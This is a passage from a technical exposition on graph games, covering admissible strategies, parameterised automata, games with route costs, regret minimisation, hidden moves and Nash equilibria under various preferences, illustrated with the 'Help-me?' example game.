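The first two rows show that the chain with repetitions is equivalent to the chain of all s_k.

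### Why these tests run in polynomial time

If the counter starts at n, storing it in the memory multiplies the number of states by at most n + 1. All three bounds on n in the first table are polynomial in g, s, t and d, whereas an exponential bound would produce exponentially large automata. The algorithm then compares the automata in time proportional to the product of their sizes and the number of edges in the game graph.

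The automata for S_12 and T_57 have at most 13 and 58 states, and the Help-me? graph has six edges, so the search covers at most 13 × 58 × 6 = 4,524 edges. In general, comparing two uniform chains on a graph with m edges by this method takes on the order of g³s⁴t⁴m steps. This bound is polynomial, but doubling the memory of both automata can multiply the number of steps by 256.

These tests don't reveal whether a uniform chain is maximal. Basset and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can decide this.

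### Putting the counter into the game

Pauly looked for a more general method that doesn't need a new loop argument for each question. A parameterised game has a counter built into its graph. Some vertices, called counter vertices, belong to neither player and have one green and one red edge. The counter determines which edge the token takes, by the same rule as in a parameterised automaton. The players win or lose, and the winning condition can be any prefix-independent one.

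Pauly proves that if the protagonist can win for some starting number, they can win for one that is at most 2^m, where m is the number of counter vertices. For a fixed starting number, we can store the counter in the vertices and get an ordinary game. We can therefore check whether the protagonist can win for some starting number by solving the ordinary game for each number up to 2^m.

For the proof, let W_n be the set of counter vertices from which the protagonist can win when the counter holds n. If the token is at a counter vertex and the counter holds n + 1, the token moves along the green edge and the counter falls to n. Play then continues until the token next reaches a counter vertex, if it ever does. From there, the protagonist can win if and only if that vertex belongs to W_n. So W_n determines W_(n+1) by the same rule for every n.

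There are only 2^m sets of counter vertices, so the sequence W_0, W_1, W_2, … must repeat a set within its first 2^m + 1 members. After that it cycles, and no new sets appear. Whether the protagonist can win from the start with starting number n depends only on W_n, so every result that occurs for any n occurs for some n below 2^m.

### How large the starting number may have to be

In a simple example from Pauly, green edges connect the counter vertices in a line that ends in a winning leaf, and every red edge leads to a losing leaf. With four counter vertices, the protagonist wins exactly when the counter starts at 4 or more. The theorem's limit is 2⁴ = 16.

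Pauly also shows that much larger numbers can be necessary. The rule that turns W_n into W_(n+1) is monotone, meaning that adding vertices to W_n never removes any from W_(n+1), because a winning strategy still wins if more ways of reaching a counter vertex count as a win. Conversely, a suitable game can implement any monotone rule. The antagonist's choices act as "and", since the protagonist must be able to win after each one, and the protagonist's choices act as "or".

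If a monotone rule cycles through several sets, none of them can contain another. Otherwise, applying the rule repeatedly would give larger and larger sets and never return to the starting set. By Sperner's theorem, a cycle of subsets of m elements therefore has at most as many sets as there are ways to choose ⌊m/2⌋ elements from m. Julio Aracena, Jacques Demongeot and Eric Goles showed in 2004 that a monotone rule can have a cycle of this maximum length.

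For m = 4, the four vertices form six pairs. A suitable rule replaces each pair with the next pair in a fixed circular list, each smaller set with the empty set, and each larger set with the set of all four vertices. This rule is monotone because no pair contains another. Suppose the red edges lead from vertices 1 and 3 to a winning leaf and from vertices 2 and 4 to a losing one.

| Counter value n | Counter vertices from which the protagonist wins |
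|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 |
| 1 | 1 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 1 and 3 again |

If the antagonist begins the game by choosing between vertices 1 and 2, the protagonist must be able to win from both. The smallest starting number that allows this is 5, and the upper limit is 16. For 20 counter vertices, the same construction requires a starting number of 184,755, and the limit is 1,048,576.

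But the part of the graph that carries out the rule may be very large, so Pauly asks how large the starting number can become if we limit the size of the whole graph and not just the number of counter vertices. A binary counter shows that it can still grow exponentially. We use two counter vertices for each binary digit, one from which the protagonist wins if the digit is 1 and one from which they win if it is 0. Adding one to a binary number is then a monotone rule that needs only a few more vertices per digit. With ten digits that all start at 0, the protagonist first wins from all ten "digit is 1" vertices when the counter starts at 1,023, and the whole graph has only about a hundred vertices. Pauly leaves the exact limit open.

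### Several counters

Comparing two uniform chains requires two counters, one for each automaton. Pauly states the theorem for any number of counters and limits each counter's starting value to 2^n, where n is the number of that counter's vertices. The proof treats one counter at a time and holds the others fixed. But the other counters may decrease before the token returns to a vertex of the counter being treated, and the limit can then fail.

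For example, take two counters, a and b, and let the antagonist choose between two tests:

- The token passes along a line of three b vertices. The protagonist wins if b is above zero at all three, and so if b starts at 3 or more.
- The token alternates between one b vertex and one a vertex, starting at the b vertex, until it finds a counter at zero. The protagonist wins if that counter is b, and so if b starts no higher than a.

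The protagonist can win exactly when b is at least 3 and a is at least b, so a must be at least 3. But a has only one vertex, and the theorem would allow a win with a at most 2. The proof is sound for one counter, but with several counters the proof doesn't support Pauly's claim that an algorithm can decide any statement about the starting numbers that uses "for every" and "there is".

### Payoffs that don't come from leaves

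Pauly uses the theorem to extend the comparison of uniform chains to any finite set of payoffs with ω-regular conditions. For example, a player might get 2 for visiting one vertex infinitely often, 1 for visiting another infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. The method adds a counter to each automaton in the game between Challenger and Prover for comparing two strategies. One chain lies below the other if, for every starting value of the first counter, some starting value of the second lets Prover win.

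This conclusion holds even though the theorem fails for two counters, because the game is unusually simple. Prover makes only one choice, between the two payoffs that Challenger has announced. The rest is a search for paths through a finite graph, and the counters matter only through the number of green moves on those paths. We can describe the possible pairs of numbers in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication of variables. An algorithm can decide every statement in this arithmetic, including whether every S_n lies below some T_j.

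Pauly draws the same conclusion for win-or-lose games with imperfect information, where the protagonist can't tell certain vertices apart, as long as the antagonist may use any strategy. The path argument covers this case too, because once both of the protagonist's automata are fixed, the protagonist has no choices left, so what they can see doesn't affect the search.

Where Pauly's more general theorem applies, it gives exponential bounds on the running time. The bounds of Basset and colleagues are polynomial but rely on payoffs that come from leaves. In the published version of their paper, they expect their approach to extend to other games with finitely many payoffs that are prefix-independent. They name games with parity conditions, which depend on the highest or lowest number that occurs infinitely often in a play, as a likely case.

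## What changes with route costs, hidden moves or known aims of the other players?

So far, a payoff has depended only on where a play ends, the protagonist has seen every move, and we have assumed nothing about the antagonist's aims. Changing these assumptions makes some earlier results fail and, in one case, restores a result that had failed.

### Paying for every move

Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, study reachability games with costs. Each of the protagonist's moves costs a positive whole number, the antagonist's moves are free, and the protagonist wants to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. A play that never reaches a goal has infinite cost. These payoffs are not prefix-independent, because removing the first moves of a play can lower its cost.

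Since lower costs are better, aVal is now the highest total cost a strategy can incur, and cVal is the lowest. Both include the cost the protagonist has already accumulated, so they depend on the whole history.

Suppose that in the Help-me? game both leaves are goals, each move to v1 costs 1, and the move to l1 costs 3. The table gives the protagonist's total cost.

| Protagonist's strategy | Help on the first visit | Help on the third visit | No help ever |
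|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| s_1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| s_2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| s_3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| s_ω | 1 | 3 | ∞ |

Any two of these strategies are incomparable, because leaving earlier gives a lower route cost if help never comes but a higher one if help comes just after the earlier departure. Every strategy is therefore admissible, and there is no longer an endless chain of improvements.

The same happens in all games of this kind. The admissibility test still works with its inequalities reversed, and Berwanger's theorem holds again, so an admissible strategy dominates every inadmissible one. To see why, suppose a strategy σ first fails the test after a history h, from which the protagonist can still guarantee a total cost of at most g. Because σ fails, it can't cost less than g from there. The protagonist can improve on it as follows:

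1. Plan the route that is cheapest with the antagonist's help, among those that keep the guarantee of g.
2. If the antagonist leaves the route, make a new plan in the same way from the current position.
3. If the guaranteed cost falls to the lowest cost the plan hopes for, secure that cost.

The total cost never exceeds g and every move costs at least 1, so the play must reach a goal. The new strategy passes the test from h onwards, never costs more than σ, and sometimes costs less. If the protagonist can't guarantee any finite cost after h, σ fails only because it never reaches a goal, whatever the other players do, although a goal is still reachable with their help. The protagonist then takes the lowest-cost route to a goal that is possible with that help.

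In the original Help-me? game, where waiting is free, this replanning can go on forever. The protagonist plans to reach l2, the antagonist returns the token, and the protagonist makes the same plan again. The result is s_ω, which loses the guarantee.

### Admissible strategies that also win

In the game with costs, s_ω is admissible although it may never reach a goal. Muvvala and colleagues call such strategies overly optimistic. In their example, one admissible strategy guarantees a cost of at most 10. Another enters a cycle where the antagonist can keep the token for ever, but it is also admissible because it may cost only 1, and no strategy that avoids the cycle can cost so little. A third strategy also guarantees a cost of at most 10, but the first dominates it, so a strategy that is certain to reach a goal can be inadmissible. This can't happen in win-or-lose games.

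Muvvala and colleagues therefore look for admissible winning strategies, which are admissible strategies whose worst-case cost is finite after every history from which the protagonist can force the token to a goal. In the table, every s_k qualifies and s_ω does not.

The replanning argument shows that an admissible winning strategy always exists. Muvvala and colleagues reach the same conclusion by claiming that some strategy attains both the best guarantee and acVal after every history, but this is not always true. Suppose the antagonist first moves to w, where finishing costs 9, or to u. At u, the protagonist can finish for 5 or take a risk that costs 1 with the antagonist's help and 8 without it. From the start, the protagonist can guarantee only 9, and planning to take the risk at u keeps that guarantee while making a cost of 1 possible. Once the token is at u, however, taking the risk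 gives up a guaranteed 5, so no strategy meets the requirement both at the start and at u.

Muvvala and colleagues also claim that a strategy is admissible winning if it passes the admissibility test and never moves from a vertex where the protagonist can force a win to one where they can't. The strategy s_ω is a counterexample. The protagonist can force a win from both v0 and v1, so s_ω never moves to a vertex where they can't, but a protagonist who follows it may never force the win.

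### Searching within a budget

A limit on the total cost avoids this last problem, because the protagonist can't go round a cycle forever. Muvvala and colleagues fix a budget B and unroll the game into a tree of all possible plays, where each branch stops when it reaches a goal or its cost exceeds B. They label each leaf with the total cost of reaching it, or with infinity if that cost exceeds B. Since the labels include the past costs, the outcome again depends only on the leaf.

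The algorithm computes aVal and cVal throughout the tree and then searches from the root for acceptable moves. It accepts a move in either of two cases:

- The move can still lead to a lower cost than any the protagonist could have guaranteed earlier on the branch.
- The move leads to exactly the cost the protagonist can now guarantee, and no strategy with the same guarantee could cost less.

When routes have costs, the algorithm must keep track of earlier guarantees. In one of the paper's examples, two routes lead to the same vertex. On one, the protagonist has passed up a guaranteed cost of 6 and must now choose a move that could still cost less than 6. On the other, both moves are acceptable. An admissible positional strategy always exists, but not all admissible strategies are positional.

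However, checking moves one at a time can accept an inadmissible strategy. Suppose the protagonist can finish at a for a total of 3 or continue to b. At b, they can finish for a total of 5 or move to c, where the antagonist chooses between totals of 1 and 9. The algorithm accepts the move to b because a total of 1 is still possible, and then accepts finishing at b because 5 is the lowest total the protagonist can guarantee there. But a strategy that makes both moves always ends with a total of 5, so finishing at a for a total of 3 dominates it.

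The algorithm can also reject good moves. The protagonist may give up a guarantee for the chance of a better result with the antagonist's help. If the antagonist then refuses to help, the algorithm still compares the protagonist's moves with the old guarantee. As in games without costs, the admissibility test is reliable only for whole strategies.

For a fixed budget B, the running time is polynomial. Muvvala and colleagues also claim that it is pseudo-polynomial when the budget varies, meaning polynomial in the value of B. But if every move costs 1 and the protagonist has two choices each time, the tree can have 2^B branches.

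The paper illustrates the strategies with simulated agents on a grid and with a robot arm. On the grid, one agent tries to reach a goal while avoiding another, and each move costs 1. From one starting position, the agent needs a budget of 12 to guarantee reaching the goal, and an admissible winning strategy with that budget takes the longer route. With a budget of 5, an admissible strategy exists but relies on the other agent's cooperation.

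The robot arm has to build an arch from two boxes with a third block on top, while a person may move blocks back. The person can undo every step, so no strategy is certain to succeed, but a robot following an admissible strategy keeps trying. The top block can be a box or a cylinder. Most actions cost 1, but moving the cylinder costs 2, so the robot uses a box when its strategy aims for the lowest cost. A win-or-lose analysis doesn't distinguish between the box and the cylinder. These examples show how the strategies behave, but not how often people would cooperate.

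### Minimising regret

Since admissibility leaves every strategy standing in the Help-me? game with costs, a player needs another way to choose. Filiot, Le Gall and Raskin (2010), in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Game Graphs*, use regret, the difference between what a player gets and what they could have got had they known the opponent's strategy. In terms of payoffs, the regret of σ against τ is

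max over σ′ of p(σ′, τ) − p(σ, τ).

The regret of σ is the largest such difference over all τ. In the original Help-me? game, where l1 is worth 1 and l2 is worth 2, the best possible payoff is 2 against an antagonist who helps at some point and 1 against one who never helps.

| Strategy | Help on the first visit | Help on the fifth visit | No help ever | Regret of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
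| s_0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s_3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s_ω | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three have the same regret, but this depends on the exact payoffs. If l1 is worth a and l2 is worth b, with 0 < a < b, every s_k has regret b − a and s_ω has regret a. So s_ω has the lowest regret when the payoffs are 1 and 5, but every s_k has lower regret than s_ω when they are 5 and 6. Dominance gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the order of the payoffs. It also distinguishes s_3 from s_50, which have the same regret, because s_50 dominates s_3.

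In the version with costs, regret limits how long the protagonist should wait. The strategies s_0, s_1 and s_2 all have regret 2. For k ≥ 3, s_k has regret k, because the protagonist's cost is k + 3 if help never comes and could have been 3. The regret of s_ω is infinite.

Filiot and colleagues compute regret by tracking missed opportunities. A player regrets a choice most if the opponent would have helped after every move the player did not make, so the algorithm records the best payoff any of those moves could have brought with help. In the original Help-me? game, a protagonist who leaves for l1 misses a possible payoff of 2, and one who always moves to v1 misses a certain payoff of 1. Adding this record to the vertices reduces finding the strategy with the least regret to solving an ordinary zero-sum game.

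If the cost depends only on which target a play reaches, the computation takes polynomial time. The player needs at most as many memory states as there are different best alternatives. If every edge has a cost, the algorithm must also record the total cost so far, and its running time becomes pseudo-polynomial.

Working backwards without this record fails, because a strategy that minimises regret from the start need not do so from a later vertex. In an example from the paper, the best strategy has regret 3 both from the start and from a later vertex. A different move at that vertex would lower the regret from there to 1, but raise the regret from the start to 4.

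Filiot and colleagues give endless play an infinite cost, so the least possible regret is finite only if the player can force the token to a target. Regret is always finite in games where endless play has payoff 0, such as the original Help-me? game.

### When some moves are hidden

Berwanger's theorem can fail even with two payoffs if the protagonist doesn't see every move. Pauly reproduces an example that Brenguier, Pauly, Raskin and Sankur published in 2017. The protagonist has to reach a target but can't tell certain pairs of vertices apart. Their only strategies are to play the action "0" some number of times and then "1", or to play "0" for ever. Playing "0" for ever is the worst strategy, and each of the others is dominated by the one that plays "0" once more, so no strategy is admissible.

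A game with a locked door has the same structure. In each round, the antagonist may secretly unlock the door, which then stays unlocked. The protagonist, who can't see the lock, either waits or pushes. The protagonist wins by pushing the door when it is unlocked, but loses for good by pushing it while it is locked. Let σ_n be the strategy of waiting n times and then pushing, and σ_∞ the strategy of waiting for ever.

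| Antagonist unlocks the door in | σ_0 | σ_1 | σ_2 | σ_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| round 1 | win | win | win | loss |
| round 2 | loss | win | win | loss |
| round 3 | loss | loss | win | loss |
| no round | loss | loss | loss | loss |

Waiting one more round never turns a win into a loss, because an unlocked door stays unlocked, and it also wins against an antagonist who unlocks the door one round later. So σ_∞ ≺ σ_0 ≺ σ_1 ≺ …, and the chain has no best member.

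If the protagonist could see the lock, they could wait until the door was unlocked and then push. This strategy would win against every antagonist who ever unlocks the door, so it would dominate every strategy in the table. The proof of Berwanger's theorem improves a strategy in this way, by changing the protagonist's behaviour after one history and keeping it the same elsewhere. With hidden moves, the protagonist must act the same way after all histories that look alike. If they push after a history with an unlocked door, they must also push after any history that looks the same but has a locked door.

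The chain is still a useful description of good play. A parameterised automaton can produce it by waiting while its counter is above zero and then pushing. Every strategy in this game lies below the chain. Unlike s_ω in the Help-me? game, σ_∞ is not admissible, because it never wins.

### Preferences between whole plays

Some preferences are hard to express as payoffs at leaves. In *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2025) instead use a finite automaton to compare two plays. The automaton reads the plays in parallel, one vertex of each at a time, and accepts if the player prefers the second. They call such a preference ω-automatic.

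An automaton of this kind can express a preference for reaching a target in as few moves as possible, or a combination of several goals. It can also leave two plays incomparable. For example, a player with two targets may have no preference between a play that visits only the first and one that visits only the second. In general, these automata can't compare long-run averages.

Bruyère and colleagues study Nash equilibria for such preferences. In a one-player game, an equilibrium is a strategy whose play no other play beats. Even a one-player game may have no equilibrium. Suppose the player can stay at v0 or move to a target, and wants to reach the target as late as possible but ranks never reaching it last. Staying at v0 one turn longer before moving is always an improvement, as in the chain of the s_k, but here there is no antagonist.

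This example has no equilibrium because there are infinitely many degrees of success. Bruyère and colleagues show that every game has a Nash equilibrium in finite-memory strategies if each player's preference is a preorder that sorts all plays into finitely many classes of equally good ones. They call these preferences ω-recognizable. In a preorder, every play is at least as good as itself, and if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

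Generalised safety/reachability games meet this condition for any number of players, because a finite graph has only finitely many leaves. They therefore always have a Nash equilibrium, even when some inadmissible strategies are not dominated by any admissible one, as in the Help-me? game. An equilibrium strategy only has to be a best response to the strategies the other players actually use, while dominance compares payoffs against all their possible strategies.

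For general ω-automatic preferences, the main questions have these answers:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do given finite-memory strategies form a Nash equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a given play that eventually repeats be the result of an equilibrium? | in NP ∩ coNP, and at least as hard as solving parity games |
| Does the game have an equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a system choose a strategy so that some equilibrium among the other players meets its requirement? | PSPACE-complete |
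| Can it choose one so that every such equilibrium does? | undecidable |

The first two results come from Bruyère and colleagues, and the other three from *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*. Bruyère and colleagues gave an algorithm for deciding whether an equilibrium exists. It takes exponential time when the number of players is fixed, and doubly exponential time in the number of players. The algorithm uses a game in which two Provers play against a Challenger. The first Prover builds a play without seeing whether the Challenger has deviated from it, because otherwise this Prover could change the original play to make the deviation look worse. The second Prover has to show that the deviation brings no gain.

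The newer paper replaces this construction with a more general notion of value, which is a set of plays rather than a number. The set contains the plays that a player can guarantee to improve upon. A polynomial-size automaton can describe this set even when some plays are incomparable, which leads to the PSPACE algorithm.

The last two questions in the table concern a system surrounded by players who pursue their own aims. The last one is undecidable because the system must find a suitable strategy. If the system's finite-memory strategy is given, checking whether some or all equilibria among the other players meet the requirement is PSPACE-complete.

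### When the antagonist's aims are known

When the antagonist's aims are known, dominated strategies can do better than admissible ones. Suppose that in the original Help-me? game the antagonist likes endless play best, then l2, then l1, and knows the protagonist's strategy. Against s_ω, the antagonist returns the token forever and the protagonist gets 0. Against s_1, the antagonist knows that returning the token leads to l1, so they move it to l2 and the protagonist gets 2. The dominated strategies s_1, s_2, s_3, … all earn this highest payoff, while s_ω, the only admissible strategy, earns the lowest.

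We can find all equilibria of such a game with a rule proved by Bruyère and colleagues. The rule applies when preferences are prefix-independent, ω-recognizable and can rank any two plays. A play is the result of a Nash equilibrium exactly when, at every vertex it visits, the owner of that vertex gets at least what they could guarantee from there. A player who could guarantee more would leave the play. Otherwise, the other players can deter any departure by responding with the strategy that holds the departing player to their guarantee.

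In the Help-me? game, the protagonist can guarantee a payoff of 1 from v0, so endless play is never an equilibrium result. The other results depend on how the antagonist ranks the three outcomes.

| Antagonist's ranking, best first | Antagonist's guarantee at v1 | Equilibrium plays |
|---|---|---|
| l2, l1, endless play | l2 | straight to l1, or to l2 after any number of returns |
| l2, endless play, l1 | l2 | the same |
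| endless play, l2, l1 | l2 | the same |
| l1, l2, endless play | l2 | every play that ends in a leaf |
| l1, endless play, l2 | endless play | every play that ends in l1 |
| endless play, l1, l2 | l1 | every play that ends in l1 |

In the first row, both players like l2 best, but going straight to l1 is still an equilibrium. The protagonist goes to l1 because the antagonist's strategy is always to return the token, and the antagonist never gets a turn to do anything else.

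Filiot and colleagues propose repeated regret minimisation as an alternative to Nash equilibrium. Each player first keeps only the strategies with the least regret. The players then recompute their regret, assuming the others have done the same, and repeat the process. In a five-round game where two players take turns deciding whether to stop, the game stops at once in the only Nash equilibrium, at costs of 5 and 7. Under repeated regret minimisation, the game continues and the costs are 1 and 3. The computation takes quadratic time on trees. On graphs whose edges all have positive costs, the algorithm unrolls the game into a tree and may take exponential time.

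### Equilibria without memory

Deterring a player from leaving an agreed play may require memory, because the others have to notice who left and respond to that player. Boros and colleagues ask when positional strategies are enough for a Nash equilibrium in deterministic graphical games. A positional equilibrium always exists with two players, but may not with three or more. Even then, the game has an equilibrium in finite-memory strategies, by the result of Bruyère and colleagues.

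Even with two players, the restriction can exclude better results. Suppose again that the antagonist in the Help-me? game likes endless play best, then l2, then l1. If the protagonist always moves to v1, the antagonist prefers to return the token every time, so the protagonist would do better by leaving. In the only positional equilibrium, the protagonist goes straight to l1. With one more memory state, the protagonist can play s_1, and the antagonist's best response is to move to l2, which both players prefer to l1.

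Boros and colleagues prove that positional equilibria exist for any number of players in two special cases. In the first, which they call play-once games, each player controls only one vertex. In the second, the game has at most three leaves, and every player ranks endless play below all of them.
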